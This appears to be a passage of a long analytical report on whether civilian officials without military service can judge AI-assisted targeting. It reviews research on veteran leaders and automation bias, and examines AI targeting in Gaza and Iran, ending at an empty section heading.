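After adjustment, leaders who had seen combat were about as likely to start a dispute as leaders who had never served. Leaders who had served without seeing combat were about 55 percent more likely to start one than those with no service, and were also more likely to start full wars. Horowitz and Stam think such leaders are comfortable with force but have never had to fear for their lives, and they cite Kaiser Wilhelm II as an example. Jimmy Carter, a submarine officer who never fought, also fits this description, and the researchers admit on a Cambridge University Press blog that a leader's background does not perfectly predict what he will do.

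The link between leaders' military service and starting disputes may hardly apply in a democracy. When Horowitz and Stam separated the most autocratic states from the rest, service without combat raised the yearly chance of starting a dispute by about 15 percentage points in the autocracies and by about 1 point elsewhere. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. Combat veterans also started more disputes in the autocracies. Horowitz and Stam suggest that violent routes to power favour people who learned from fighting that force works, while other systems filter them out. After the Second World War, for example, Dwight Eisenhower became president rather than his more aggressive colleagues Douglas MacArthur and Curtis LeMay.

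Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start conflicts than states under civilian control. He suggests that American officers may owe some of their caution to the civilians above them, who can punish them for a failed operation, a check that a junta does not face. Territorial threats may also explain part of the difference. Military rule tends to arise in countries whose neighbours threaten their territory, and once researchers account for those rivalries, military dictatorships are no longer clearly more likely to start conflicts than dictatorships run by civilian parties.

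In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts compared what American officers, who answered to civilians, and civilian officials recommended when the United States was considering force. Horowitz and Stam reanalysed his data and report that senior officers, apart from commanders in the field, were no keener than civilians to intervene, but were keener to escalate once a war had begun.

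Gelpi and Feaver found that the United States started fewer disputes when more of its political elite were veterans, but used more force in the disputes it did start. The finding about force matters more for targeting, because officials make most of their decisions about casualty thresholds and rules of engagement after they have decided to fight. A cabinet with many veterans might start fewer wars but accept looser limits in the ones it fought. This is a guess, because a dispute's level of force is a poor measure of how many noncombatants died in it.

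In Congress, veterans and non-veterans appear to differ only slightly. Earlier research found that military service had a negligible effect on how members voted on foreign policy and defence. *Out of the Service, Into the House* argues that those studies covered too wide a range of votes, and that researchers should look for an effect on narrower questions, such as civilian control of operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. Tier (2021), in a dissertation at Duke University, examined voting records and sponsored bills and found small but distinct differences in how veterans behaved. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025), which studies how politicians talked about casualties in the same two wars, still calls the effect of service on their behaviour "a central puzzle".

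### Caution and skill

A leader who starts fewer disputes is not necessarily better at judging when to start one. A president who refused every use of force would look ideal by this measure, even if one of the refusals was a disaster. Deciding whether to go to war is also very different from deciding whether a building matches its description in a target folder. Horowitz and Stam's data end in 2001, long before any leader had to consider a confidence threshold for AI targeting. Their theory also covers only heads of state, and they note that lower-level officials might behave differently.

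It is also hard to know how much of any difference comes from service itself. People who volunteer for the military may already differ from people who don't. Some volunteers seek out combat while others avoid it, and few veterans of either kind go into politics. Voters then elect only some of those who do, and may prefer veterans when they expect trouble. Horowitz and Stam try to address this last problem by accounting for recent threats to the country, but they cannot remove all the others.

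One survey gives somewhat better evidence of the effect of combat because it followed the same Americans from 1965, when they were finishing high school. By 1982, those who had deployed to Vietnam were more sceptical of an active foreign policy than those who had served elsewhere. This suggests that war changed their opinions, but not that it made them better at spotting a bad estimate.

Some well-known episodes count against a simple link between service and skill. President Johnson and Robert McNamara, who graded North Vietnamese targets over lunch, were both veterans. Johnson had spent only a few months in uniform as a naval reserve officer, but McNamara had directly relevant experience, having analysed bombing operations for the Army Air Forces. Harold Brown, who corrected McNamara on where to attack a supply route, was a physicist. Donald Rumsfeld, a former Navy pilot, dismissed General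 Shinseki's estimate of how many troops Iraq would require. These cases cannot prove that service is useless, because nobody records the errors it prevented.

### What an official without service may lack

Directing AI targeting calls for three kinds of competence, and military service mainly provides one of them, military knowledge. How much knowledge it provides depends on the job. An artillery officer has probably worked from target lists, while a supply officer may never have seen one.

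Knowing how a headquarters works could help an official ask better questions. Someone who has worked in one knows that a captain produced the casualty estimate on a slide, perhaps in a hurry, and may think to ask to speak to the captain. An official without that background depends more on military assistants to point out what a briefing omits. The assistants may not know either, just as military reviewers approved the coordinates of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without catching the error.

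Inexperience could also make an official too deferential, because it is uncomfortable to contradict a general about war without having served. But military service teaches deference too, and a former captain would have to overrule the kind of people he spent years obeying. The studies of disputes do not measure either effect, and both probably vary a lot with temperament.

Officials who never served probably have an advantage over veterans in one respect, because they have less reason to favor a particular service. A former pilot may overrate what aircraft can achieve, or protect the air force's budget when a cheaper drone from another service would do.

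### When experience is out of date

Veterans know most about the kind of war they served in. After Vietnam, the US Army prepared mainly for a large conventional war and set aside much of what it had learned about fighting insurgents. An officer who trained in that army and later entered politics would have known a great deal about tank warfare in Germany but fairly little about fighting insurgents in Iraq.

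Winning may make the problem worse. Horowitz and Stam found that leaders who had fought on the winning side of an earlier war were more likely to start a war once in office. They expected this, reasoning that success teaches people that force works. But the next war may differ from the one those leaders fought in.

Targeting software could mislead a veteran whose experience is out of date. For an infantry officer in the early 2000s, a report of an enemy vehicle usually meant that a person had seen it and thought it looked hostile. A detection from a vision model means that some pixels resemble the vehicles in the training images. A veteran who treats the detection like a human sighting will trust it too much, whereas a novice might ask what it is based on. A veteran who has kept up with the technology would ask too.

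Some of what officials learn in military service remains useful. People still get tired, maps still contain errors, and someone driving at night may still be a farm labourer going home from an olive press. An official who learned there how often first reports are false can use that lesson when judging the output of an AI targeting system.

### The waiting period for defense secretaries

American law treats recent military service as a risk in a secretary of defense. The National Security Act of 1947, which created the post, barred anyone who had been on active duty as an officer in the regular forces within the previous ten years. Congress shortened the period to seven years in 2008, then restored it to ten for retired generals and admirals in 2021. The worry is that a recently retired general will still think like a general and will favour his old service and former colleagues.

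Congress has three times waived the rule that bars recently serving officers from becoming secretary of defense. In September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, it allowed President Truman to appoint George Marshall, who had led the Army in the Second World War, but declared that it did not want to approve another military man for the post. It granted no other waiver until January 2017, when it approved one for James Mattis, a Marine general who had retired in 2013. The Senate voted 81 to 17 in favor and the House 268 to 151. Four years later Congress approved a waiver for Lloyd Austin, who had left the Army in 2016, by 69 to 27 in the Senate and 326 to 78 in the House.

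Congress has granted three waivers, two of them in four years, which suggests that it does not regard the rule as vital when a president asks for a particular general. The usual argument was that the country needed that general's experience. The rule has nothing to do with competence, since it temporarily keeps out the people with the most military knowledge and admits people who have none.

The waiting period also did not apply to Pete Hegseth, who took office only about four years after leaving the military, because the National Guard is not part of the regular forces. That exemption makes sense if the danger is a general's ties to other generals, since a Guard major like Hegseth has few such ties.

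Ukraine requires a civilian defence minister but no waiting period. Yevhen Khmara, a major general in the country's security service, told parliament on 19 August 2026 that he had resigned from military service and was now a civilian, according to Bereziuk's *Yevheniy Khmara officially became Minister of Defense*. Parliament approved him as minister the same day. His resignation satisfied the rule, but it can hardly have changed how he thinks.

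### Hegseth and Fedorov

Khmara replaced Mykhailo Fedorov, who had been minister for six months and whose background was almost the reverse of Hegseth's.

Hegseth has a degree from Princeton and a later one in public policy from Harvard. He served in the Army National Guard from 2002 to 2021, earned two Bronze Stars and left as a major. He also ran two veterans' groups and presented a weekend programme on Fox News, according to CNN's *Pete Hegseth Fast Facts* (2026), but none of these jobs was technical.

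Two weeks after taking office, Hegseth told staff that the book of deployment orders the secretary approves every couple of weeks had struck him "like a thud", because he remembered reading his own orders to find out where he was going and for how long. "Every one of those signatures affects a human being," he said, in the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth Town Hall at the Pentagon*. A secretary who had never served might well have treated the book as paperwork. But Hegseth was thinking of American troops, and remembering what it is like to be deployed may not help an official much in imagining who is inside a targeted building.

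His service did not make him reliably deferential either. He loosened limits on commanders, as some of them had wanted, but he went against the advice of the commanders he consulted when he gutted the programme for protecting noncombatants. Both decisions favoured speed and force. His opinions explain them better than his time in the Guard does, especially since Mattis and Austin had served far longer and did not share all of those opinions.

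Fedorov had no military experience when he became Ukraine's youngest defence minister in January 2026. He had been a manager and marketer more than an engineer, though people often call him a technologist. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's most effective defense minister?* (2026) recounts his career. He graduated from a faculty of sociology and management, founded a digital marketing agency, and ran the digital side of Volodymyr Zelensky's 2019 presidential campaign. As minister for digital transformation, he oversaw Diia, an app that holds Ukrainians' passports and driving licences, and in 2022 he helped launch the Army of Drones, a programme to build drones and train their operators.

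Fedorov started with money and data. He ordered an audit that found overspending of about $6.6 billion, and he gave ministry officials lie-detector tests, dismissing those who failed or refused. He put some purchases out to open tender, which he says cut the price of 155mm artillery shells by 16 percent almost immediately. Hindustan Times' *Ukraine’s army gets a performance review* quotes a witness who saw "two different co-ordinate systems" at a war council in early July. The generals complained there about Fedorov's purchases of missiles and ammunition. He answered that the successful campaign to isolate Crimea depended on drones he had bought in an emergency, with money borrowed from the salary budget.

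Fedorov's main opponent was General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, who had trained in Moscow and served in the Soviet artillery. Lesia Bidochko, a lecturer in Kyiv, said that Syrskyi viewed the war in terms of operational command and immediate battlefield needs, while Fedorov seemed to treat many military problems as matters of organisation and incentives, according to Ya Libnan's *Resignation of Ukrainian Defense Minister exposes competing visions within Ukraine’s leadership* (2026). Fedorov wanted Syrskyi removed and says that Syrskyi responded by giving Zelensky an ultimatum. Zelensky dismissed Fedorov on 15 July, and thousands protested.

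Fedorov then publicly accused Syrskyi of blocking reforms when "the war has changed completely". Syrskyi replied that the General Staff had never opposed the ministry. Associated Press' *A tech innovator and an old guard general are the focus of Ukraine’s political crisis* (2026) sets out both men's records, and Syrskyi's suggests he had some understanding of the war. He oversaw the defence of Kyiv in 2022 and the counteroffensive near Kharkiv that autumn, but also the long and costly battle for Bakhmut. Zelensky dismissed Syrskyi a week after dismissing Fedorov.

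Soldiers and veterans were among those protesting for Fedorov, which makes it harder to read the quarrel as a lesson about ministers who have never served. The quarrel was also mostly about purchasing, reform and how the army treats its men, and hardly about who picks targets. Fedorov's background probably helped him with purchasing, which may matter as much to targeting as any direct order. It is less clear that he knew how to judge a detection model, since running a marketing agency and a government app does not require that skill.

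Fedorov owed nothing to the generals, as one might expect of an outsider, but he has since moved closer to the companies. *Europe ‘seriously lagging’ on military AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he is now setting up a defence firm, Mission Defence, and that he told AFP Alex Karp of Palantir is one of its investors. This does not show that he favoured any supplier while in office. But a minister from the technology industry can have ties there as strong as a former soldier's ties to his regiment, and no waiting period covers them.

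Of the three ministers, Khmara has the background closest to targeting. He commanded the security service's special operations centre and oversaw its long-range drone strikes on Russia, according to Powers (2026), in *Parliament votes through Yevhen Khmara to succeed Fedorov as defense minister*, but he had never served in government before July. If he does well, it will be hard to know whether his experience with the strikes was the reason, because three ministers in two very different wars are too few to separate the effect of earlier experience from the effects of character, president and luck.

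### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test skill more directly by giving people the same decisions and checking their answers. They might take 100 target folders from past operations, some sound and some with a known fault, such as an outdated record, a location that nobody had checked independently, or a score from a model trained without data from snowy conditions. The participants would include combat veterans, veterans who had not seen combat, engineers, and people with none of these backgrounds. For each folder, each participant would question a staff officer and then approve or refuse the strike.

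The researchers would have to count both kinds of mistake. Suppose that 20 of the 100 folders are faulty, and that two officials each refuse 18 of those. The first also refuses 42 sound folders, and the second only 7. A study of how often leaders use force would show that the first official is more cautious, but not that the second is much better at the job.

Researchers would have difficulty finding enough people, because Hegseth is only the 29th secretary of defense. If one group caught 50 percent of the faults and another 60 percent, researchers would need nearly 400 judgements of faulty folders from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each person judged many folders, since one person's answers tend to be alike. They would therefore have to recruit former appointees, congressional staff and officials from allied countries, and hope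 that these people behave as a secretary would.

Researchers can't randomly assign military service, so participants who had served would still differ from the rest in other ways. But researchers could randomly assign half of those without service to a week's course on how staffs build a target folder and how detection models fail, and could give some participants in every group an independent tester to consult. If the course or a good tester brought the novices up to the veterans' level, a president choosing a secretary could worry less about the candidate's service record and more about who would be advising the candidate.

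## Do the people who approve AI recommendations catch their errors?

In the spring of 2026, Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, Lyngaas reports. How much this protects noncombatants depends on how often those humans reject the AI's wrong recommendations. Outsiders cannot watch officers at Central Command approve strikes, but researchers have given people simpler tasks, shown them a machine's answer, and counted how often they accepted it when it was wrong.

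### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is relying too much on a machine. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is preferring one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine's is better.

People have died both because crews trusted automated systems too much and because they trusted them too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed, and its crews were used to leaving it on automatic settings. The crew of the warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing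 all 290 people on board.

A good approver has to tell sound recommendations from faulty ones. A general warning to trust machines less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have saved the airliner's passengers.

Automation bias also takes two forms. A person can act on a wrong recommendation, which is an error of commission, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning, which is an error of omission. The officials who reviewed the Belgrade target in 1999 made an error of omission, since their databases showed no embassy at that address and they assumed there was none. An officer whose software finds no school near a target could easily assume the same about the school. The experiments below test only errors of commission.

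### Friendly or hostile

Horowitz, who also worked on the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

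In each of the ten real rounds that followed, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, so anyone who always followed it would have been right only about half the time.

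Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How often they did so after advice from the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured in three ways and combined into an index:

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
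| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People who know nothing about AI are a little wary of it. Those who know a little feel able to judge it but do not yet know where it fails, and those who know a lot are more selective. If this is right, a secretary of defense who has read a few articles about AI could be a worse judge of its advice than one who has read none.

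A difference of five percentage points is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so people with some background in AI may differ from the others in ways that also affect how readily they change their minds. The top of the scale also has few people in it, since only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

It is also unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little". In the raw averages, reliance peaks among people with about the average background. The coefficients from the statistical model, which adjusts for age, education and other differences, put the peak at about 0.42 on the index. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so by that estimate reliance rose with knowledge for the great majority of them.

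The larger problem is that changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. On the practice pictures, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft right (53 percent), barely better than tossing a coin. Someone that unsure would be sensible to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. Participants who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Skill at the task, and not only knowledge of AI, may therefore help protect people from AI errors.

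One of their results does measure whether people followed the advice at the right moments. Among participants who had done badly in practice and knew little about AI, about half of the changes they made on the AI's advice corrected a mistake, and the rest made a right answer wrong. Among those who knew the most about AI, nearly 70 percent of the changes corrected a mistake. This is better evidence that knowledge helps than the curve is, although it also compares people who differed to begin with.

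### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were also no older than 25 and had attended university. They compared wrong answers only for the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
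|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18% | 8% |
| General trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| "AI is more accurate than humans" (percent agreeing minus percent disagreeing) | +27 | −7 |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, even after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI.

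These percentages make both groups look better than they were. Wrong advice can change only the answers of people who were already right, because everyone else already agrees with it. If participants were right about as often as in practice, about a third of the public and a tenth of the cadets gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. These estimates are rough, and the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

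The cadets may have done better because they all learn some AI, practise making decisions under pressure, and expect to use such systems in combat. But they also volunteered for the study, received a small course credit, and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

Their data provide little evidence that knowledge of AI was the reason. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly revised version of the background index, close to the level at which Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts the most reliance. Background in AI also had no detectable effect on who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for cadet status. But they tested only for a linear effect, so they could have missed a curved relationship.

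Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Relying on such a description is reasonable if it is true, but it did not help in the experiment because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An official who hears from a programme manager that a system has passed extensive tests faces much the same risk of trusting a description that does not reflect the system's accuracy.

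Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. That rate is probably too high. Their 1,592 trials for the public roughly match the total number of easier rounds in which the public received AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 percent ≈ 1,580), so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right and had no reason to change their answer.

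Future officers outperformed young people without service on one narrow task. This is weak evidence of how a colonel with 20 years of service, or a 55-year-old deputy secretary who used to run a company, would perform. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants, older officers and members of other services, who may do better or worse.

### Officers who support what they do not trust

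During an exercise in 2020, Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, then commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, asked, "How do I trust this system?" *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023) starts from his question and studies the corps's targeting software. Paul Lushenko of the Army War College has since surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College, which train the people from whom the services will choose their generals and admirals.

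*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes two experiments. In the first, officers read about an imaginary AI system and rated how much they trusted and supported it. Four groups read descriptions that said whether the system worked on the battlefield or at the level of overall strategy, and whether a person or a machine supervised it. A fifth group read a description without these details.

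Officers were most wary of machine-supervised AI that made strategic decisions. Their trust in it was 18.8 percent lower than in the fifth group, and their support was lower by about as much. Support for machine-supervised battlefield AI was about 6.5 percent higher than in the fifth group, but officers did not trust it to the same degree. Lushenko suggests that officers felt obliged to accept a kind of warfare they were uneasy about, because their superiors believe that the faster side will win.

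An officer can reasonably want a system he does not fully trust if going without it means being slower than the enemy. A civilian secretary who asks generals whether they support a new targeting system may therefore hear "yes" from people who expect it to make serious mistakes. The secretary would learn more by asking how often they expect it to be wrong.

In the second experiment in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), officers rated nine randomly generated cases from a large war. The cases differed in what the AI did, how precise it was, how much control people kept, how many noncombatants died, and who regulated the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control and international rules applied.

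These are sensible preferences, and they count against the claim that soldiers simply defer to machines. But Lushenko told the officers how precise each system was and how many people it had killed. An officer approving a strike doesn't know the death toll and may not know the system's precision. Lushenko also asked the officers what they would trust but gave them no errors to find. More educated officers trusted AI less in the first experiment, which could mean they understood its limits or were just more suspicious of it.

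Both surveys date from October 2023, before most of these officers could have used current models. Lushenko calls the participants in the first survey a convenience sample, which means they do not represent the military as a whole.

### Public opinion in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, January 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States about how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. It is easy to confuse with Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, which also covered 9,000 people in nine countries, but it measured attitudes rather than skill, because participants had no task to perform and no advice to judge.

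People in every country accepted most of the uses, which ranged from analysing satellite images to identifying targets for air strikes. Support was lowest everywhere for a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Britain was the only country where average support for that system fell below the middle of the seven-point scale, at 3.89.

The best predictor of support for military AI was whether people thought AI was good for society in general. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 points for more hawkish views on the use of force. If politicians think like their voters, a minister who is enthusiastic about AI in hospitals and tax offices may well be enthusiastic about AI targeting too, although that enthusiasm is not evidence of how well AI selects targets. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more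 supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them want their own side to have a technology they fear.

The West Point results show that such attitudes are a poor guide to skill. Cadets trusted AI in general about as much as the public did and found it more exciting, yet they followed its wrong advice much less often. A Senate committee that asked a nominee for secretary of defense whether he trusted AI would learn very little about how he would judge its recommendations.

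### What an approval proves

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance spoke about what pressing an approval button proves. Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed AI education and specialised training for targeting staff. The official record, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, all from advocacy groups and research institutes. The Pentagon and its suppliers were absent, so no witness could say how often officers refuse a recommendation.

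An approval shows that an authorised person agreed to a strike, but not that the person looked at the evidence or would have noticed a fault in it. Refusals are more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a system is wrong once in 200 recommendations and an officer approves 2,000 in a row. About ten of those recommendations were probably wrong, and he caught none of them. But a count of refusals would not be enough to show that an officer catches errors, because one who knew about the count could refuse a few recommendations at random.

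A commander could test the people who approve AI recommendations by inserting some with known faults and seeing who catches them before anything is fired. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. The commander's test would give a secretary of defense an error rate for the human check, which is more useful than an assurance that a human was present.

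Real systems are also harder to supervise than the one in the aircraft experiment, because they are usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. The Army's goal implies 72 seconds per decision. At that pace, a person checking a system that is wrong once in 200 recommendations would encounter a mistake about once every four hours. More accurate software would give that person even less practice at finding mistakes.

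### Does training help?

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI under which the people who use or approve such systems should be trained to understand them well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. Pfaff and colleagues think nearly everyone in the armed forces will need some understanding of AI and data.

The evidence that training works is promising but indirect. The cadets had received training and did better, and Horowitz and Kahn's more knowledgeable participants were better at choosing when to follow advice, but neither study assigned training at random. The curve also doesn't show that a short course would make a beginner worse, because it compares different people rather than following the same people as they learn.

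Whoever designs the curriculum that NSPM-11 requires could easily include practice in questioning AI recommendations and checking them independently. A course that mostly demonstrates what AI can do might increase confidence faster than judgement. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that the best defences against misplaced trust make people think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Some explanations of how a system reached its answer can even increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

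Pfaff and colleagues recommend that commanders watch a system work in conditions like those they will use it in. An officer who has seen a model trained on desert images fail in snow is more likely to expect such mistakes. A civilian official could attend the same demonstration. Watching the system fail for an hour might prepare the official better than a day of lectures, though researchers would need to test this too.

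### A test for senior officials

None of these experiments included a secretary of defense, a deputy or an undersecretary. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly junior military staff would do it, rather than people in the White House. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht write in *Integrators at War* (2025) that AI for high-level decisions about going to war has received comparatively little attention.

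Such decisions are different because an official is more likely to get several pages of analysis from a language model than a label on a picture, and can ask the model questions. The model may give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. The official may also never discover the mistake. Müller and colleagues point out that if a president orders a pre-emptive strike because software interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack, it is nearly impossible to establish afterwards whether an attack was coming.

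A recommendation also reaches a senior official after other people have approved it. If each of two people independently followed 8 percent of wrong recommendations, fewer than 1 percent would get past both. But the checks are not independent if the second person sees the same screen and knows that the first has agreed. A civilian official may therefore defer to the general as much as to the machine, and none of the experiments separates these two effects.

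Researchers could adapt the target-folder test for veterans and non-veterans and run it in war games that officials already attend. An AI system would propose 30 strikes, with written reasons, and participants could question both the system and a staff officer. Nearly all the proposals would be sound, but late in the session one would misidentify its target and another would miss a clinic, so the test would cover errors of both commission and omission. Half the participants, chosen at random, would learn that a four-star general had endorsed every proposal. Serving officers would review the same strikes for comparison.

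Researchers would need about 180 people in each group to have the same 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the cadets and the public. The Pentagon has fewer Senate-confirmed civilian posts than that, so they would again need to include former and allied officials. Serving officials might also refuse to take part, because a leaked score could end a career. Researchers could offer to publish only group averages and give participants their own results privately.

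## Could civilian officials direct AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran?

Outsiders know more about how armed forces used AI to choose targets in Israel's war in Gaza and the American war with Iran than in any other campaign. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials, and neither government has published the records that would confirm it. But the evidence is detailed enough to examine what civilian officials decided and what they could have checked.

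### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military has used at least two AI systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new software had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

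Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for *'Lavender'* (2024), published in +972 Magazine. They told him the system had at one point marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the system was right about 90 percent of the time. After that, officers could act on the list without examining why the software had picked someone. One of the six said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

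If 10 percent of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, about 3,700 people did not belong on it. By this account, someone had measured the error rate and someone senior had accepted it. A longer check was also feasible. Spending five minutes on each name would have taken about 3,100 hours, or roughly four working weeks for 20 analysts.

The officers also said that the number of people the system marked depended on the threshold commanders set, and that when commanders defined a Hamas operative more loosely, it began to mark police officers and civil-defence workers. Another source said that developers had trained the model using employees of Gaza's Hamas-run interior ministry as examples of operatives. A minister can form a view on whether a police officer is a legitimate target without knowing how to train a model.

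The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The directives may well require that, but the officers were describing what they did in practice. A defence minister could have compared practice with the directives by having someone outside the targeting staff check how long each of a few hundred approvals took.

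### The limit of 20

Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted 15 or 20 noncombatant deaths in a strike on a junior militant and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The New York Times reported similar numbers in December 2024. On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the military's high command let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 noncombatants at risk. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers usually expected no noncombatant deaths and were rarely allowed to risk ten or more.

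A second order, on 8 October, allowed all strikes together to endanger up to 500 noncombatants a day. The American limit in Iraq in 2003 did not cap the total. The Israeli high command dropped its cap after two days and tightened some limits on single strikes in November. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

The casualty limit probably mattered more than the software's mistakes. If officers ordered 100 strikes on junior militants with an error rate of 10 percent, they would attack the wrong man ten times. A limit of 20 bystanders per strike would allow those strikes to kill up to 2,000 bystanders. Most strikes presumably fell well below the limit, but even with an average of two bystander deaths per strike, the bystanders killed would outnumber the misidentified men by 20 to one. This fits Lindsay's suspicion that loose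 rules of engagement did more than automation bias to raise the death toll.

The Times traced the orders to the high command. Under Israeli law the chief of staff answers to the defence minister and the cabinet, and the minister, Yoav Gallant, told troops on 10 October that he had lifted all restraints. Public accounts do not establish whether he or the cabinet chose or approved the figure of 20.

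Inexperience explains little here. Gallant was a retired general who had led the military's Southern Command during the 2008–09 Gaza war, and the war cabinet also included Benny Gantz, a former chief of staff. Both men knew what a casualty limit was and had the authority to ask for it.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. At five minutes per target, Pete Hegseth would have needed more than 83 hours to review them. By 11 March, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, or about one every three minutes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

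The armed forces had prepared for this pace for years. Lyngaas reports that General Kurilla has said his staff built a system to attack more than 1,000 targets a day while he ran Central Command. Civilian officials who funded that system could have asked at the time how many people it would take to check that many targets.

A secretary could still review some targets, but he would have to choose them carefully. At five minutes each, he could read 12 target folders in an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 1,000 folders are faulty. A random 12 would include at least one faulty folder about 11 percent of the time. He could instead ask for every target that is close to homes or schools and whose record nobody has checked for five years. If 50 folders met that description and 5 of them were faulty, a random 12 of the 50 would include at least one faulty folder about 76 percent of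 the time. He could also order staff to hold all 50 targets until someone had looked at a recent photograph of each.

The 86-second figure also makes the problem look harder than it was, because it measures how fast weapons arrived, and staff had chosen many of the first day's targets long before. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers describe a target list that the United States has built up over decades, and say that people would normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. President Trump also chose when to start the war. He had less control over what Iran did afterwards, but he could have delayed the opening strikes by a week for more checks, at some risk of losing surprise.

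Speed also raised the political question of whether more strikes would achieve the war's purpose. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, reportedly told the White House that he had mostly run out of designated targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that leaders confused the number of targets struck with progress towards winning. Civilian officials are responsible for judging that progress, which no targeting software was doing for them.

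### The school in Minab

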